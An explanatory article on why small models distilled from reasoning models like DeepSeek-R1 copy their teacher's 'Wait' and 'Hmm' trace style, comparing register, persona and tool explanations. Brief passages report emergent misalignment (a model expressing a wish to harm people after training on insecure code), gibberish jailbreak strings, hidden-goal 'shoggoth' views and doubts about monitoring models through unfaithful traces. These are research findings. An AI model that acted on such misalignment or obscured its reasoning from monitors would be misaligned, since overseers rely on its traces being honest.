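# How distilled reasoning models inherit the style of their teacher's reasoning traces

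## What a reasoning trace is and how a smaller model is trained on one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The best-known early ones, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), cost a lot to run, so developers often train a smaller model to reproduce a large model's traces. The smaller model gets better at mathematics and code, and it also picks up the large model's style, including its use of "Wait" and "Hmm". Researchers disagree about whether this style is a way of writing that spreads through data, a tool the smaller model needs for solving problems, or the thinking of the character that users meet in its answers.

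### A trace and its voice

*Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) includes a complete reasoning trace from R1. In the puzzle, a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the task is to find the number of blue golf balls. R1 begins with "Okay, let's see", restates the puzzle and halves 16 to get 8. After a "Hmm", it halves 8 and reaches the answer, 4, about 110 words into the trace. The trace continues for about 440 more words. R1 repeats the two halvings ("Wait, the problem says half of the balls are golf balls"), pictures the balls, redoes the calculation with fractions and then with the letters T, G and B, checks the question for trick wording, and counts the golf balls that are not blue. It then writes "All angles checked" and gives its final answer in one sentence.

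Everything before that final sentence is the *reasoning trace*. Models such as R1 put tags around the trace so that software can separate it from the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in its formal description of a model's output.

The *trace voice* is the recognisable style of this text. In the juggler example, where the puzzle itself needs only two divisions, the voice consists of the casual opening, the first person, hedges like "That seems right, but", running commentary ("Got that down") and, above all, the habit of going back.

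A *marker* is a word or phrase that signals doubt, checking or a change of direction, such as "wait", "hmm" or "let me double-check". Researchers count markers because a simple text search finds them, but the totals depend heavily on which phrases are on the list. Lippmann and Yang searched 16,710 successful R1 traces for four classes of phrase, which they call pivots. The traces averaged 2,713 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.5 pivots, or one pivot every 29 tokens. This rate overstates how often the model second-guesses itself, because about two thirds of the pivots belong to a class that includes "Therefore", which is common in any mathematical writing. The class that includes "Wait" and "Oh" averages about 19 per trace. These figures are rough, since the averages for the four classes add up to 104 rather than 93.5.

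*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts what it calls reversals per 1,000 tokens, using a narrower list: "wait", "hold on", "oops", "on second thought", "actually" and a few more. "Wait" alone makes up 87% of the matches. Nobody has yet checked the list against hand-labelled traces, so the study uses it to compare models, not to count real changes of mind.

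A *register* is a way of using language that goes with a situation and that many different speakers can adopt. Legal prose is a register, and so is thinking aloud at a whiteboard. Trace voice resembles a register at least in that it suits one setting and jars in another. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an example from the French AI company Mistral, whose engineers added long reasoning traces to the training data for the chat version of its small models. Scores on science and mathematics benchmarks rose, but the chat model also began producing internal monologue and constant backtracking, which Mistral judged "undesirable and unnatural for a general-purpose chat model".

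A small model trained on a large model's traces visibly resembles it from the first words. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), one of the large model's traces opens "Okay, so I have this vector problem here", and the small model's trace for a problem about the divisors of 196 opens "Alright, so I need to figure out".

### Learning to predict the next token

At every point in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. To train it on a text, developers adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually follows. In *trace distillation*, a larger model, the *teacher*, writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each of many problems, and a smaller model, the *student*, learns to predict them token by token. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter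 Qwen model on traces from R1 and from QwQ-32B-Preview, another early reasoning model, and needed only about 17,000 examples.

The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's trace followed by those of its answer, and p is the student's probability. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. One at 0.01 adds 4.6, and one the student was nearly sure of adds almost nothing.

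The sum weights every token equally, so a "Hmm" counts as much as any token in an equation, and the loss doesn't distinguish the tokens that helped solve the problem. In the juggler trace, about four-fifths of the terms come after the 4 first appears. Developers usually keep only traces that end in a correct answer, but this filter accepts or rejects whole traces, so the student also learns to predict the false starts in the accepted ones.

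The student probably learns the teacher's voice more easily than its mathematics. Phrases like "Okay, so" and "let me check" recur across traces and push the student's weights in the same direction each time, whereas an equation is specific to one problem. If the student seldom wrote such phrases before training, it also gives them low probabilities at first, so they add a lot to the loss until it learns them.

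Li and colleagues mention that a student can also be trained on the teacher's *logits*, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a trace the teacher gives 60% to "Wait", 30% to "So" and 10% to everything else. A student trained on the logits gets all of these figures, while a student trained on text gets a single word, drawn at random in those proportions. Given enough traces, both methods teach the student nearly the same probabilities, because the loss on text is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. The student therefore learns from text both where and how often to write "Wait". The practical difference is large, though, because matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's scores and, in the simplest version, a vocabulary that both models share. Training on text requires neither, so anyone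 can download a file of traces and use it to train any student in the teacher's style.

Reinforcement learning works quite differently. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples 16 attempts per question and scores each against the rest of its group:

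A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer has a reward of 1, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so training pushes the model to make a "Hmm" in a successful attempt more likely, along with the tokens around it. The model must first have written that "Hmm" on its own, whereas in distillation the teacher supplies it.

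### How DeepSeek made R1's traces

People trained small models on large models' output before reasoning models existed. Li and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, which learned to chat from ChatGPT's responses. Distilling long traces became widespread with R1. OpenAI's o1 came earlier, but R1's full traces were visible, which is why Lippmann and Yang chose it as their teacher. DeepSeek also released six distilled students alongside R1. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is detailed enough to show where people intervened in the wording.

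DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been tuned for chat or reasoning. It applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, an approach now called *zero-RL*, and named the result R1-Zero. The model was rewarded only for getting the final answer right and for using the tags around the trace. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer and included more checking. Late in training, the word "wait" became much more frequent, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) re-examines the origin of this change. The traces were also hard to read. They mixed Chinese and English and tended to use "we" or no pronoun at all.

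DeepSeek then deliberately changed the voice of the traces. It wanted a few thousand *cold-start* examples, which are traces used to train the base model before a new round of reinforcement learning. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational first-person style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also used its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to polish the text and translate each trace into the language of its question.

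DeepSeek says its motivation for rewriting the traces in a conversational first person was "primarily product-driven", because users find a trace more intuitive and engaging when it reads like someone's own thoughts. It acknowledges that users may trust such traces more than they should, and writes that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate human-like intelligence. The rewriting contributed much more to the "I" and the chatty tone than to the checking and reflection, which were already in R1-Zero's traces.

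DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning again, adding a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward left mathematics scores roughly unchanged and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer traces they can read.

DeepSeek then collected its main training set from the model at this stage. It sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the correct ones, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. Another 200,000 or so covered general tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote traces for some of these. Those traces also had to follow instructions on style: short paragraphs, a conversational tone, no technical formatting, and an opening that works out what the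 user needs. In the published example, the user requests a short poem about tentacles, and the trace starts "Okay, I need to help the user". The training data therefore includes this voice in traces for light verse as well as algebra. The whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and code, with only about 6% from the general samples.

DeepSeek used this set twice. It trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on the set, then applied a last round of reinforcement learning to produce the final R1. It also trained six smaller models on the set: four Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models of 8 and 70 billion. The smaller models received plain next-token training for two to three passes over the data, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the students' reasoning data therefore came from an intermediate version of R1, not the released model.

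On the 2024 AIME, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning on the same Qwen base model. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 47.0% for the model DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

### The teachers in use in 2026

R1 is nearly two years old and still serves as a teacher, but so do many other models. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven teachers with 4 to 671 billion parameters, including R1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. The chemistry study with the narrow marker list uses traces from Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen3-8B as the student.

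According to Hariri and colleagues, the gpt-oss teacher models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which is also used as a teacher, itself learned from curated traces.

Teacher models also differ in the style of their traces. *Learning to Reason* (2025) trained medium-sized models on traces from either R1 or gpt-oss. The two groups of students reached similar accuracy in mathematics but differed in how much they wrote.

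Yang and colleagues measure how unfamiliar each teacher's writing is to a given student before the student trains on any of the traces. Their measure is the average of −log p per token, the same quantity as in the training loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, it is 0.83 on R1's traces and 1.36 on gpt-oss-20b's, which means this student gives R1's tokens a typical probability of about 44% and gpt-oss-20b's about 26%. All the teachers worked on the same 5,000 mathematics problems, so the gap reflects how they wrote their solutions more than the content of the problems. It doesn't isolate style, though, because a teacher's choice of an unusual method also raises the average.

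## Three views of whose voice a trace speaks in

Training on R1's traces makes a student model more likely to write "Okay, so" and "Wait", which explains why it sounds like R1. There are three views of what the student has learned. The register view is that it has learned a convention of writing, much as a law student learns to draft contracts. The persona view is that it has taken on the manner of a particular character, the same one that writes its answers. The tool view is that it has learned something that helps it solve problems. Some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

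### Thinking aloud as a register

A register depends on what the speaker is doing, unlike a regional accent, which depends on who is speaking. The linguist Michael Halliday described the situation behind a register using three variables: field (the subject matter), tenor (the relationship between the people involved) and mode (the channel). A contract, for example, deals with obligations between parties who may end up in court, and the written text has to stand on its own, so people who draft contracts come to use words like "hereinafter" whatever their temperament.

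In a trace, the field is usually a problem with a definite answer, and the tenor is that of someone talking to themselves. The mode is writing, but a model can't delete a token after producing it, just as a speaker can't take back a word. If the model changes course, it has to do so in the text, and "Wait" is an ordinary English way of doing that. On the register view, most of the trace voice comes from this situation, and any model can pick it up from examples.

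If thinking aloud is a genre, its texts should have recognisable parts. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) describes a way to label the sentences of traces from many models using Schoenfeld's Episode Theory, an account of how people solve mathematics problems in stages such as reading, planning and verifying. The fact that a scheme for human problem-solving carries over to these traces gives the genre idea some support, but the support is limited because almost any sentence will fit one of the labels.

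*Inherited, Not Invented*, by Zhizhuo Kou and colleagues, gives the most developed linguistic treatment. It follows "wait" through the training history of open models, "exactly as a historical linguist reads a word". The paper borrows the idea of *grammaticalization*, the process by which an ordinary word turns into a grammatical marker. English "going to", for example, first described travel, then came to mark the future, and was shortened in speech to "gonna". A word undergoing this process starts in a construction that people already use, then becomes more frequent, settles into a fixed position, loses some of its form and attaches to neighbouring words. Kou and colleagues measure these changes with counts that don't require judging what the model was doing when it wrote the word, such as the share of "wait"s that open a sentence, the share still in the standard form "Wait,", and the share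 in chains like "Wait, wait".

This framing suits the register view because a word's history belongs to the language rather than to any one speaker. A model that writes "Wait" may not be stopping for anything, just as a person who says "gonna" may not be talking about travel. "Wait" also seems to spread by copying, since most of the models that Kou and colleagues traced acquired it from training data rather than through reinforcement learning. But a word with a long history can still mean something to the person using it. Kou and colleagues allow for this, and separately test whether "wait" becomes more likely after they plant an arithmetic error in a trace.

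Developers can also change the register deliberately. *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?* (2026) describes Chinese models that learned to write their traces in wenyan, or Classical Chinese, a terse literary language, while still giving short, direct answers. On three Chinese reasoning benchmarks with limits on output length, the traces became shorter and fewer responses ended without an answer. Presumably nobody would conclude that the models had acquired a classical scholar's outlook. A comparison with compact modern Chinese confirmed that brevity was the main benefit, but the register also had some effect, since wenyan often gave somewhat higher accuracy with slightly longer traces.

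R1's history fits the register view in one respect. A student that writes "I" as R1 does has inherited DeepSeek's editorial decision, so it would be odd to treat the pronoun as evidence about the student's sense of itself.

This view's weakness is that registers do carry information about speakers. People who hear "hereinafter" in conversation will guess that the speaker is a lawyer, and they'll often be right. A language model trained on human text learns the same associations between how people write and who they are, so when it learns a style, it could also learn traits of the people who write that way.

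### The Assistant's own thinking

The persona view builds on these associations. In its main statement, *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model learns to simulate characters by predicting enough text that requires it to do so. For example, to continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his former colleague is applying for, it has to keep track of what he wants and what he hides.

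Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several writers from 2022 onwards. They think it's risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant character, as readers do with characters in a novel.

Marks and colleagues' account of how training generalises is the important part for distillation. Training on output y for input x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. They use this to explain some otherwise strange results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Another model, trained to write insecure code, expressed a wish to harm people. The bird training changed the model's beliefs as well as its vocabulary, which no one would expect from a simple version of the register view.

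One way to make the idea precise is to treat training as Bayesian updating over characters. For two candidate characters a and b, a training example changes the odds between them as follows:

P(a | x, y) / P(b | x, y) = [P(y | x, a) / P(y | x, b)] × [P(a | x) / P(b | x)]

Suppose a student's Assistant is at first 99 times as likely to be a calm expert as an anxious checker, and each R1 trace is twice as likely to come from the anxious checker. Ten traces multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the anxious checker is now about ten times as likely as the calm expert. R1's distilled students trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. But suppose instead that a calm expert, when thinking aloud, would write "Wait" just as often. The ratio is then 1, and no number of traces changes the odds. Whether the register view or the persona view is right about traits depends largely on this ratio. (Real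 training is messier than this. Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that fine-tuning amounts to this kind of updating, and judge it somewhat too strong.)

The setting of an example affects the ratio. When the prompt explicitly requests insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious, because writing it is following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting instead. The tags around a trace might have a similar effect. If the student has learned that text between them is someone thinking aloud, the tags already explain the "Wait"s, which are then weak evidence about the writer's character. So the persona selection model is compatible with a student that copies R1's voice and keeps its own personality.

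The model's prediction also may not extend to traces, because it is about the Assistant, and it isn't obvious that the Assistant writes the trace. Marks and colleagues briefly address this when discussing "neuralese", a language humans couldn't read that models might develop in their traces because it improves performance. If a network treats its trace as the Assistant's thoughts, the trace should stay readable, since the characters the network learned from think in human language. The network might instead treat the trace as an internal computation that helps it simulate the Assistant, in which case there's no such reason to expect readable text. They say it is unclear which of these is true.

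Which view is right matters a lot for a distilled student. If the trace is the Assistant's thinking, training on R1's traces changes the Assistant directly. If it is a computation underlying the Assistant's answers, training may change how the model plans without necessarily changing the Assistant, much as a novelist given someone else's working notes may plan differently but keep the same hero.

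Other writers have proposed stronger or looser versions of the model. The essay *llms roleplay characters* presents a strong one, in which post-training teaches the network that a single persona, the Assistant, produces all of its text, which would include the trace. This version is easier to test, and some known cases fit it poorly. Marks and colleagues describe one in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its trace confirmed the sum, but its answer first called it incorrect and then reversed itself. Their best guess is that the network was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and one inclined to say "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. That's possible, but if separate processes wrote the trace and the answer, the result would look much the same.

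The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes a looser view. It treats the Assistant as a privileged persona among several and describes a model's character at any moment as a combination of many traits. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) looks for several personas within a single trace. The forum post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* questions how anyone would measure personality in a trace.

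### Objections to the persona model

Some critics doubt that a persona has much to do with reasoning. The forum essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now, but describes a simple kind of reasoning that it says "has nothing to do with personas". The model generates an answer, writes "wait…", generates a different answer from scratch, repeats this a few times and picks the best. This requires mechanisms to avoid repeating an answer, to write "wait" a few times and then stop, and to compare the candidates with the question.

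The essay still allows a persona to affect both the answers the model proposes and the one it picks. The essay's example is a robot that wants to make coffee when a baby is in the way. A friendly character wouldn't think of kicking the baby aside, or would reject the idea after considering the result. This division seems sensible, but the essay offers the loop as a plausible sketch, not as a finding about real networks. The loop also explains only part of the trace voice. It accounts for "Wait", which separates one attempt from the next, but not for phrases that don't mark a new attempt, such as R1's "Okay, let's see" and "Got that down" in the juggler puzzle.

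Critics also object that the persona model is too easy to fit to results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced, not malicious, so if training on insecure code had left the model's behaviour otherwise unchanged, a defender could have said that the persona model implied this result. Defenders reply that the code in those experiments contained vulnerabilities that nobody had asked for and served no purpose, which makes malice or sarcasm a better explanation than ignorance. They have a stronger case with the bird names, since few people today use archaic names for birds.

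The objection has more force with reasoning traces. The persona model could explain why a student of R1 turned out anxious in ordinary conversation, but it could also explain why one turned out calm, because calm people also say "wait" when they work through a problem. Testing the view on distillation requires predicting in advance which traits R1's traces are evidence for.

Marks and colleagues have doubts about their own model. Part of their evidence is that post-trained networks reuse internal representations from pretraining, including representations of character traits. But researchers may find these inherited representations because they are the easiest to interpret. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could produce behaviour that no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text. They haven't noticed their model's predictions getting worse over 2025,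 when post-training grew substantially, but this is only an impression.

They are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does. What they call the *shoggoth* view, after a monster in a popular meme, is that the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The *operating system* view is that the network is neutral machinery that runs the character. The *router* view, which falls between these, is that some simple mechanism chooses which character to run. In one of their hypothetical examples, developers train a network to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network switches from Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, rather than learning to lie. The router view is especially relevant to traces because a network that can switch characters by topic might also switch at the tag that ends the trace.

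One of their experiments makes it harder to identify the speaker in a trace. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user turn in which the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless dice calculation, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the turn with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many variants, while the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice, so finding those preferences in a trace wouldn't be enough to show that the Assistant is speaking there.

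### A working tool

On the tool view, "Wait" matters because of its effect on the text that follows. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument for this view in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They start from a failure they call silent divergence, in which a model makes an early mistake and every later step follows sensibly from the one before. No contradiction appears, so a model that corrects itself only when it meets a contradiction will continue to a wrong answer. To avoid this, it has to question a step that looks fine.

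Doubts of this sort are mostly false alarms. In four reasoning models that Kim and colleagues examined, on average only 24% of the corrections that began without a visible error came when the trace had actually gone wrong. They argue that the doubts are still worth having, because an alarm that is often wrong is more useful than a precise one that never goes off. Their argument is convincing as long as rechecking takes little compute and seldom leads the model to abandon a correct answer. It would also explain why R1 keeps checking long after it has solved the juggler puzzle, since the habit helps on hard problems even though it is wasted on easy ones.

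Kim and colleagues call the habit of putting doubt into words *epistemic verbalization*, and they give a formal account of why it helps. Let Y be the correct answer and sₜ the problem plus the trace up to step t. The entropy H(Y | sₜ) measures the remaining uncertainty about Y. They suppose that the model internally assesses how well the trace is going. The model produces each token from the text before it, so they argue that an unwritten assessment can't influence later tokens. Once the model has written "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", that doubt can influence what it writes next.

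They then assume that whenever the entropy is above some threshold η, writing a token of doubt lowers it by at least δ, and their proof takes for granted that no other token raises it. If the model writes such a token with probability at least ρ at each step, the expected number of steps until the entropy falls to η is at most

E[H₀] / (ρδ)

where E[H₀] is the expected entropy at the start. For example, with 3 bits of uncertainty at the start, doubt on 2% of tokens and a gain of 0.1 bits each time, the bound is 3 / 0.002, or 1,500 tokens. (Kim and colleagues give a lower bound, with η subtracted from E[H₀], but that can be too low, because the last expression of doubt may take the entropy below η.) Even occasional doubt is therefore enough, and the result doesn't depend on the model ever running into a visible error.

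The conclusion of this argument follows mostly from its assumptions. If every expression of doubt is sure to reduce uncertainty by a fixed amount, enough of them will remove it. H can also reach zero because the model has become confident in a wrong answer, since their setup computes H from the model's own probabilities.

The claim that unwritten assessments have no influence is also too strong. These models are transformers, which compute each token using stored activations from all the earlier tokens, not just the words. Writing does add something, because a written token goes back in at the network's first layer, where the model can start further rounds of computation on it. That is a good reason to write down intermediate results, but it applies equally to a subtotal, so it doesn't show that writing down doubts in particular is useful.

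The tool view can explain why the voice is in the training data and why the student improves, but the training loss alone explains why the student copies the voice. The loss treats useful and useless tokens alike, so a student trained on traces containing "Wait" would learn to write it even if it didn't help. Usefulness affects which traces are in the data, because reinforcement learning favours the teacher's successful attempts or developers keep only traces with correct answers.

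Results from adding and suppressing the hedges suggest that they are useful. Kim and colleagues recovered about 15% of failed attempts by inserting a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?". In a companion paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), they attribute a loss of accuracy in mathematics to training that suppresses a model's expressions of uncertainty.

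### Useful text that may not be thought

In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) accept that a trace helps the model but reject the idea that it records thinking. They object even to the term "reasoning trace", preferring "intermediate tokens". People usually say "aha" when they suddenly change their minds, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a model writes it, the only difference at the next step is one more token in the text. A trace may sound human because the model imitates what they call "cultural routines" in its training data, an explanation close to the register view.

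Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(success | T + A) > P(success | T)

Training on traces teaches the model to write a suitable A for itself, but doesn't require A to make sense to a human. Researchers have found strings of apparent gibberish that get models to comply with harmful requests, so text can steer a model without meaning anything to a reader.

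Kambhampati and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from models trained on mazes, each paired with a record of a search algorithm solving it. In some versions, they paired each maze with the record for a different maze. Models trained only on these swapped records still solved mazes with high accuracy, as did models trained only on correct ones. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two. The researchers infer that a consistent pattern may matter more than what the text means. Because the models learned only mazes and formal search records, the experiment shows what is possible, but it's less clear how far the result applies to English traces in a large model.

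A second finding, closer to distillation, is that students trained on R1's long, meandering traces were more accurate than students trained on traces that people could follow easily. Yet human readers rated R1's traces the least interpretable. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that what helps a student model differs from what helps a human reader. They also found that showing people a trace made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) addresses the same worry by asking what an observer can justifiably infer about a model from its traces alone.

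Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They object only to treating traces as meaningful for users, and explicitly exempt research on how the tokens help the model. They can therefore agree with Kim and colleagues that "Wait" is useful, but the two groups differ on why. Kim and colleagues argue that the doubt it expresses carries information about whether the trace can be trusted, while Kambhampati and colleagues hold that it may help only because it shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, whatever it appears to mean.

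An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by inserting a phrase that is just as common in traces but expresses no doubt, such as "Okay, moving on". In their main test, Kim and colleagues compared inserting four phrases of doubt or rechecking with inserting no phrase. Their result shows that inserting such phrases helps, but not that the doubt in them is responsible.

### Where the views meet and part

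The register and tool views are compatible, and Kim and colleagues hold both. They describe putting uncertainty into words as a "linguistic habit", and report that 800 training examples are enough to instil or suppress it, far too few to teach much mathematics. The column layout for long division is also a convention, but a schoolchild who copies it gets more answers right, even without knowing why it works. If "Wait" is like this, a student model's use of it is good evidence about the model's accuracy but weak evidence about its character.

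The persona and tool views can also both be true. A conscientious person checks their work, so making the Assistant's character more conscientious would be one way to get more checking. A student that learned to recheck its algebra this way would probably also be more hesitant when someone asks it for advice. If checking is only a convention for solving problems, the hesitation should stay in the trace.

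The warning from Kambhampati and colleagues conflicts with the persona view less than it seems to. A novelist can have a detective say "Aha!" without discovering anything at that moment. A trace could likewise express what the Assistant is thinking and still be a poor record of what the network computed. The persona view requires only that traces express the Assistant's thinking, but anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its traces also needs them to record the network's computation accurately.

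The three views still conflict when stated in their purest form. The table shows what each would predict on five questions. Most of these predictions follow from the arguments above rather than from statements by the researchers.

| Question | Learned register | The Assistant's own thinking | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the voice originate? | In text that the model trained on | In characters learned during pretraining, from which post-training selects | In training that favours successful attempts, which keeps what helps |
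| Does the student follow its teacher or its base model? | The teacher, after few examples | Both: the traces pull it towards a character that its base can already simulate | The teacher, where the student can make use of the habit |
| Does removing the voice hurt accuracy? | Hardly, if the steps of the solution remain | No clear prediction | Yes, most of all where mistakes give no visible sign |
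| Do traits travel with the voice? | No, only the manner of writing | Yes, if the traces are evidence of those traits | Only traits that help solve problems |
| Do trace and answer share one character? | Not necessarily, since one speaker can use several registers and several speakers can share one | Yes on the strong reading; Marks and colleagues leave it open | No clear prediction, since a useful trace need not express a character |

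## Whether the voice comes from training data or from reinforcement learning

A student model learns to write "Wait" from R1, but it is less clear where R1 learned it. DeepSeek's rewriting made the traces more conversational, but the word was already frequent in R1-Zero, R1's zero-RL predecessor. The tool view would be favoured if reinforcement learning produced the word because it helped, whereas the register view explains more if R1-Zero's base model had already picked it up from text.

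### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* includes part of a trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. After some algebra on an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the first step. DeepSeek attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in the training run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

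Part of that jump may be due to longer responses. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer. DeepSeek didn't adjust its counts of reflective words for length, so longer traces would have raised the counts even if the model wrote "wait" at a constant rate. The increase in length can't explain why the word was so rare at the start.

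Early critics objected that base models already reflect. They made this point about the open replications of R1-Zero, most of which started from Qwen models, but they hadn't tested the base model that DeepSeek used. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and found reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, the base model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A reward for correct answers is unlikely to produce a stage direction like that.

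The systematic count by Liu and colleagues measures reflection more than voice. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false positives, and searched for 15 less ambiguous phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They counted a response only if a language model also judged it reflective. By this test, nearly all the base models they tried reflected at least some of the time. The wording differed between model families. Llama models often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" and "verify again" were common in Qwen2.5 and never appeared in the DeepSeek models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data explains these preferences, as the register view would predict.

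Reinforcement learning did make R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model. But on nearly half of the questions examined, its reflective responses were no more accurate than its other responses to the same question.

A model can learn to check its work without learning to sound like R1. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1's training in which the model learned fairly complex self-correction but never took on the "Wait, wait" tone. Evidence about where a model's self-correction came from therefore doesn't settle where its voice came from, or vice versa.

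DeepSeek concedes that its base model had been "exposed to a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it didn't deliberately include synthetic OpenAI data in the last phase of pretraining. On this account, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. R1-Zero's use of "wait" may well have come from those web pages.

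### Counting "wait" in 120 models

*Inherited, Not Invented* examines how often reinforcement learning creates the voice, which a few quotations from one base model can't show. Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in the output of 120 models and, where possible, in the output of the base model each one came from. They sampled several solutions per problem, mostly from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and counted every spelling of the word. They report the rate per 1,000 tokens so that long traces don't inflate the figures. They treat a model as lacking the word if its rate is below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, or one "wait" in 20,000.

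Eighteen of the models were trained with zero-RL from base models that used "wait" less often than the threshold. The bases were Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral models with up to 32 billion parameters. In 17 of the 18 runs, use of "wait" stayed below the threshold, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but part of that gain comes from learning to handle the prompt, since its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scores 35.8% with a different prompt.

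By the end of three zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues carried out themselves, "however" made up more than 99% of the sentence openers on their list, and "hmm" and "hold on" were almost absent.

Kou and colleagues chose one of their rules for counting runs after seeing some results. Several released models had scored far below the accuracy their developers published, so the rule excludes any run that scored below half the published figure or had too many cut-off responses. Changing the rules partway through would normally be a reason for suspicion, but here it makes little difference, because 22 of 23 runs fit the pattern without that rule.

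Training on traces had the opposite result. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces whose base models did not use "wait", 13 started using it, all at a rate of at least 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, ten times the threshold. Some of them also went through reinforcement learning afterwards, but others were fine-tuned only on traces.

The fairest comparison is among models built on the same base. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. So do two zero-RL models trained from it, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, even though DAPO's developers had published an example of "wait a moment" emerging during training. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Its accuracy on MATH-500 is 89.5%, slightly below that of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. This suggests that a model can do about equally well with or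 without the word on problems of this difficulty, though harder problems might be different.

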